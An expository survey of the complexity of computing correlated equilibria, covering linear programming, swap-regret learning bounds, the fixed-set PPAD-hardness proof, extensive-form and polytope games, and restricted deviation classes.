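Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each can go or wait. If both wait, each receives 6. If only one goes, that driver receives 7 and the other receives 2. If both go, they crash and receive 0. A mediator picks one of the three combinations without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to go or wait, so waiting gives 4 on average and going gives 3.5. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going gives 7 and waiting gives 6. Neither driver therefore gains by disobeying. Together they receive 10 on average, more than the 9⅓ they get in the best Nash equilibrium.

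In general, a correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution μ over joint choices x such that

E[uᵢ(φᵢ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(x)]

for every player i and every function φᵢ from player i's choice set to itself. The function φᵢ is a plan for disobeying, such as "go whenever the mediator says wait". In an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, no such plan gains more than ε.

A Nash equilibrium of a concave game is also a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator always recommends the same joint choice. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is therefore no harder than finding an approximate Nash equilibrium, a problem that Papadimitriou and colleagues placed in PPAD.

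A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player gain from a constant function φᵢ, which means choosing a strategy before hearing the recommendation. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the mediator picks one of the three moves uniformly at random and recommends it to both players, so they always tie. A player who commits in advance to any one move wins, loses and ties equally often, and so gains nothing. But a player who hears "rock" can win by playing paper. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

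### Linear programming and the "ellipsoid against hope"

For a game given as a payoff table, the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities. With two players and 100 actions each, there are 10,000 unknown probabilities and 19,800 inequalities, one for each player, recommended action and alternative action. Linear programming solves this quickly, even though finding a Nash equilibrium of such games is PPAD-hard.

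With 50 players who have two actions each, there are only 100 inequalities but about 10¹⁵ probabilities. In 2008 Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden found a polynomial-time algorithm for such games, which they called "ellipsoid against hope". It searches for a set of rules, one for each player, for changing the recommended actions so that the players' total gain is positive at every combination of actions. No such set exists, because the game has a correlated equilibrium.

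For each candidate set of rules, the algorithm finds a distribution for each player that the player's own rule leaves unchanged. For example, if a rule switches from stag to hare with probability 1/2 and from hare to stag with probability 1/4, this distribution puts 1/3 on stag and 2/3 on hare. When all players draw independently from these distributions, following the rules does not change any player's expected payoff. The candidate therefore fails, which gives a cut for the ellipsoid method. After polynomially many cuts, the joint distributions found so far are enough to rule out every candidate. By duality, some mixture of them is a correlated equilibrium, and solving a small linear program gives the weights.

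The algorithm requires a fast way to compute expected payoffs when players randomise independently, and a manageable number of actions for each player. Concave games fail the second requirement. The linear program would have a probability for every point of a continuum and a constraint for every function φᵢ. If each player picks a single number, a grid of 100 values is a reasonable substitute, but in 50 dimensions a grid with 100 values per dimension has 10¹⁰⁰ points. Some finite games have the same problem. A card player with two options at each of 50 decision points has 2⁵⁰ complete plans.

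### Learning with low swap regret

Players can also reach correlated equilibria by learning. In each of T rounds, a learner makes a choice and then observes that round's payoff function. The learner's average swap regret is the most it could have gained per round by applying one function φ to all its choices. Suppose a mediator picks a past round at random and recommends to each player the choice that player made in that round. If every player's average swap regret is at most ε, the result is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium.

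With N actions, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's 2007 algorithm needs about N/ε² rounds. In 2023, *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, by Peng and Rubinstein, and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, by Yuval Dagan and three coauthors, reduced this to (log N)^(Õ(1/ε)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

For constant ε, this is polynomial in log N, so it remains polynomial in the size of the game even when N is exponential in that size. It gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme for concave games and for extensive-form games, which are described by a tree of moves. It also shows that correlated equilibria need less communication than Nash equilibria in bimatrix games. Two players who each know only their own n × n payoff table can find an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium by exchanging polylog(n) bits, whereas finding an ε-approximate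 Nash equilibrium requires almost n² bits for some constant ε.

The drawback is that the number of rounds has 1/ε in its exponent. With N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and ignoring constants and hidden factors, the new algorithms need about 10²⁸ rounds for ε = 0.1 and about 10²⁸⁴ for ε = 0.01.

No learning algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. Dagan and coauthors proved that a learner who plays fewer than N/4 rounds against a suitable adversary has average swap regret of at least order 1/(log T)⁵. Their adversary rewards one action at a time, so its payoffs are not linear in the strategies of an extensive-form game. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, removed this limitation. For a game tree with m nodes, average swap regret ε can require at least

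exp(Ω(min{m^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}))

rounds.

Their proof represents each of the N actions by a random n-dimensional vector with entries ±1/√n. Each vector's inner product is 1 with itself and close to 0 with any of the others. A linear payoff can therefore reward one action and give the rest almost nothing, even when there are exponentially many actions in n dimensions. The learner cannot guess which vectors the adversary will use later.

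This bound holds even for learners with unlimited computing power and needs no complexity assumption. However, it concerns the worst sequence of payoffs, which the other players in an actual game might not produce. An algorithm that reads the description of the game might also find a correlated equilibrium without simulating any learning.

### From correlated equilibria to fixed sets

Earlier PPAD-hardness proofs offered little help in ruling out such an algorithm. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is another one, and Anagnostides and colleagues knew of no technique for proving PPAD-hardness that works when the solutions form a convex set. They started from the imitation game, with payoffs

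−‖x₁ − f(x₂)‖² and −‖x₂ − x₁‖²,

where f maps the cube [0, 1]^d into itself. They measure distance by the root mean square of the coordinate differences, so the cube has diameter 1 and the payoffs lie between −1 and 0.

The Nash equilibria of this game give the fixed points of f, but its correlated equilibria can avoid those points. For example, in one dimension, let f(x) = 2x − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1, so that the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The mediator recommends 0.359 or 0.641 to player 1 and 0.4 or 0.6 to player 2, each with probability 1/2. The players both receive their lower number or both receive their higher number with probability about 0.854.

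With squared distances, a player who is unsure of the target does best by choosing the target's average value. When player 2 is told to play 0.4, player 1's average choice is 0.854 · 0.359 + 0.146 · 0.641 = 0.4. When player 1 is told to play 0.359, the average of f(x₂) is 0.854 · 0.3 + 0.146 · 0.7 ≈ 0.359. Each recommendation matches the average target, so both players follow their recommendations.

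In every exact correlated equilibrium of the imitation game, each recommendation to player 2 is an average of recommendations to player 1, and each of those is an average of values f(x₂). So if S is the set of player 2's recommendations, every point of S is a weighted average of points in f(S). Anagnostides and colleagues call a nonempty finite set S a *fixed set* of f if it lies in the convex hull of f(S). In the example, S = {0.4, 0.6} is a fixed set because f(0.4) = 0.3 and f(0.6) = 0.7, and the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 contains both points of S.

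A fixed point is a fixed set with one member, and the points of a cycle also form a fixed set. In an ε-fixed set, weighted averages of images approximate the points with an average error of at most ε. An ε-approximate correlated equilibrium gives a 2√ε-fixed set.

In one dimension, a fixed set can be used to find a fixed point quickly. f must map some member to a point at or below the smallest member, and another to a point at or above the largest. The graph of f therefore crosses the diagonal between these two members, and bisection finds the crossing. In higher dimensions, a fixed set can be far from any fixed point. A quarter turn of the unit square about its centre permutes the four corners, so the corners form a fixed set, but the only fixed point is the centre.

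### Slowing down the map

To make fixed sets reveal fixed points, Anagnostides and colleagues replace f with a slower map that has the same fixed points,

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x),

where α is a small positive number. At α = 1/2, the slowed quarter turn takes each corner of the square to the midpoint of a side, and repeating it leads to the centre. The cycle of corners is gone.

More generally, let x₁, …, x_k be a cycle of f_α, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of f. Each step has length at most α, so any two points of the cycle are at most kα apart, and the displacements f(xᵢ) − xᵢ differ from each other by at most (L + 1)kα. The displacements sum to zero because the cycle returns to its start, so none is longer than (L + 1)kα. If α is at most δ/((L + 1)k), every point of the cycle is therefore a fixed point of f up to an error of δ. For L = 1, cycles of up to 1,000 points and δ = 0.01,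 α = 0.000005 is small enough.

This argument fails for general fixed sets, where each point is an average of several images. In the one-dimensional example, {0.4, 0.6} remains a fixed set at every speed α, but the weights change. At α = 1, 0.4 is 3/4 of its own image plus 1/4 of the image of 0.6. At α = 0.1, the images are 0.39 and 0.61, and the weights are 21/22 and 1/22.

The proof makes use of this difference by running several copies of f side by side at different speeds. The combined map is

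g(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ʳ⁾) = (f_α₁(x⁽¹⁾), …, f_αᵣ(x⁽ʳ⁾)).

A fixed set of g must have the same weights in every copy. With the weights 3/4 and 1/4, the points in the copy at speed 1 can be 0.4 and 0.6. In the copy at speed 0.1, the difference between the two points must be half the difference between their images. But the map in that copy increases distances by at most a factor of 1.1, so the two points must be equal, and their common value is a fixed point of f.

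The same happens for any weights if the speed can go to zero with the weights fixed. In the limit, each point is a weighted average of the points. A point that is extreme in some direction can only be an average of equally extreme points, so if the weights connect all the points, the points must coincide. The weighted displacements also cancel at every speed, so the common point is a fixed point.

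With finitely many copies, an adversary could adapt the weights to the speeds. To bound the number of copies, the proof uses a random walk on the k points of the fixed set, with the weights as probabilities. The entropy of the walk's position, a measure of its uncertainty, grows with the length of the walk but never exceeds log k. With r lengths, one for each speed, the entropy therefore rises by at most (log k)/r between some two consecutive lengths.

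At the corresponding speed, the map moves so slowly that the points the walker can reach in the shorter walk are close together. The longer walk adds little uncertainty, so its points are also close together, and it is long enough for their displacements to nearly cancel. Nearby points have similar displacements, so each displacement must be small, and one of the points is an approximate fixed point of f.

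Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* how they arrived at this proof. In May they had shown only that the problem is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction. After working on fixed sets for most of a year, they could prove PPAD-hardness for sets of constant size in low dimensions. OpenAI's model GPT-6.0 Astra then supplied the argument with several speeds, and they simplified it.

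### Short lists and high accuracy

The theorem for games concerns two players who each choose from [0, 1]^d and whose payoffs are quadratic in their own choice. For every C ≥ 1 there is a c > 0 such that finding a d^(−c)-approximate correlated equilibrium that uses at most d^C joint choices is PPAD-hard. Every mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, so finding such a mixture within the same limits is also PPAD-hard.

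The exponent c depends on C because longer lists require more speeds. The number of copies grows like the logarithm of the permitted number of points, and each copy is slower than the last by a constant factor. The slowest speed is therefore one over a power of the permitted number of points, and the errors in the output must be smaller than that speed.

Without a link between accuracy and list length, fixed sets would be easy to find. Applying f repeatedly from any point x₁ gives x₂, …, x_M. Every point except x₁ is the image of the previous one. Treating x₁ as the image of x_M causes an error of at most 1, so the average error is at most 1/M. So 1/ε points are enough for an ε-fixed set in any dimension. With d^C points, this method reaches accuracy d^(−C), so c must be greater than C unless P = PPAD.

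If P ≠ PPAD, the theorem rules out algorithms that run in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε), because some fixed C bounds the length of their lists at every inverse-polynomial accuracy. It does not rule out every algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, because the list can grow as ε shrinks. The hardness result for correlated equilibria is therefore weaker than the one for Nash equilibria, where the imitation game rules out both kinds of algorithm.

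The result extends from explicit lists to programs that draw recommendations at random from exponentially many joint choices, provided the program is accurate enough for that many choices and the reduction may use randomness. Two draws from such a program then include an approximate fixed point in one of the copies with probability at least 3/4.

The same reduction gives a lower bound without any assumption about PPAD. Finding a fixed point in d₀ dimensions can take 2^(Ω(d₀)) evaluations of the map, even for randomised algorithms. The game has d = O(d₀ log d₀) dimensions, and each payoff evaluation uses only O(log d₀) evaluations of the map. An algorithm that can only evaluate payoffs therefore needs 2^(Ω(d/log d)) queries to find a correlated equilibrium within the limits of the theorem.

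### Polytopes and game trees

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved hardness for multilinear games on polytopes, where payoffs are linear in each player's own choice. These games cannot contain the squared distances of the imitation game, so the proof moves the squares into the constraints. Let T(x) = min(2x, 2(1 − x)), a map whose graph looks like a tent, and let T⁽ʲ⁾ be the result of applying it j times. Then

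x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T⁽²⁾(x)/16 − … − T⁽ᵐ⁾(x)/4ᵐ.

For x = 1/4, the first two steps give 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16, the exact value. The right-hand side has 2ᵐ linear pieces, but a few inequalities per step describe it, using extra variables that the player also chooses. The player gets a higher payoff by making these variables as large as the inequalities allow. With m = 10, the error is less than 0.0000003.

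Adding a constant number of players who copy other players' choices allows the payoffs to contain products. With this construction, finding a correlated equilibrium written as a polynomially long list is PPAD-hard when ε is exponentially small. Assuming the PCP theorem for PPAD, the problem is also hard when ε is one over a polynomial.

The polytopes in this proof do not come from game trees, so extensive-form games remained open. In November 2026, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues) showed that finding an exact correlated equilibrium of these games is in PPAD for any number of players, if players never forget what they did or knew. The mediator recommends a complete plan to each player before play begins, and needs at most 1 + N(N − 1) combinations of plans for a tree with N end points.

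Their algorithm starts from an approximate Nash equilibrium in which each player randomises over few plans. These plans may have exponentially many combinations, so the algorithm selects a few combinations and gives them probabilities that preserve the gain from every deviation. As in bimatrix games, a linear program then adjusts the probabilities to make the equilibrium exact, if the starting approximation is accurate enough.

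Cheval and colleagues proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-hard when the output must respect a particular quadratic limit on the number of combinations. It is unknown whether the problem is hard without a limit. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), by the same six researchers as the paper on fixed sets, gives an efficient algorithm for games in which players move between states that everyone can observe, provided the number of players is fixed and play lasts for a finite number of rounds.

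### Fewer ways to deviate

Restricting the functions φᵢ that an equilibrium must withstand also makes the problem easier. The table shows what is known for a fixed number of players. "Polynomial time" means polynomial in log(1/ε), and the last row refers to outputs whose lists have polynomial length.

| Permitted deviations | Payoffs linear in own choice | Quadratic | General concave |
|---|---|---|---|
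| Constant or linear | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Polynomial dimension | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Time polynomial in 1/ε; as hard as contractions if ε is exponentially small |
| All functions | PPAD-hard at exponentially small ε | PPAD-hard at ε = d^(−c) | PPAD-hard at ε = d^(−c) |

Constant deviations, which ignore the mediator's recommendation, give coarse correlated equilibria. Simple learning rules also find these equilibria. In matching pennies, players who take small gradient steps circle the Nash equilibrium without reaching it. But if a mediator picks a random step of a long enough run and recommends the strategies played then, the result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

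The ellipsoid against hope also works for linear deviations, because a matrix describes each one. Given a deviation φ, the algorithm must find a distribution from which φ brings no gain, whatever the other players do. When φ is linear, the algorithm can find a fixed point of φ by solving linear equations, and always recommend that point. This works for any concave payoff.

A set of deviations has polynomial dimension if each deviation φ in it is a linear combination of polynomially many given functions. Polynomials of degree 3 are one example, and any short list of functions is another. The fixed points of these deviations can be hard to find, but with linear payoffs it is enough to find a distribution whose mean stays the same when φ is applied to every point, which is easy to compute. This is not enough for nonlinear concave payoffs. If the mediator recommends 0 or 1 with equal probability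 and φ sends both to 1/2, the mean stays at 1/2, but a player with payoff −(x − 1/2)² gains 1/4 by deviating.

With quadratic payoffs, the slope is a linear function of the player's choice and has only about d² coefficients. The algorithm nests three ellipsoid searches. The outer one looks for the equilibrium. For a given φ, the middle one finds the distribution by searching over the slope's coefficients. For each candidate slope function, the inner one either solves the variational inequality or shows that the function is not monotone. For polynomial payoffs of degree p, the time grows like a power of d^p. The imitation game has quadratic payoffs, so restricting the deviations turns a PPAD-hard problem into one that can be solved in polynomial time.

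For general concave payoffs between 0 and 1, applying φ repeatedly gives an approximation. If the mediator picks a point from the list x₀, φ(x₀), φ(φ(x₀)), … of length M, deviating by φ moves the player one place along the list. The gains add up to the difference between the payoffs at the two ends, so the average gain is at most 1/M. This gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

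Reaching exponentially small ε is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction in an arbitrary norm, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. This is true even if each player has only one possible deviation. Let f be a contraction with gap γ, give the players the payoffs −‖x − y‖ and −‖y − f(x)‖, and let f be the only deviation for both. If both players' gains from using f are added together, two terms cancel and the total is

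‖x − y‖ − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ γ‖x − y‖.

In an ε-approximate equilibrium, the average total gain is at most 2ε, so the average distance between x and y is at most 2ε/γ. Player 2's condition then implies that f moves y by at most 5ε/γ on average, so some recommended y is an approximate fixed point. Because γ can be exponentially small, ε must be exponentially small too.
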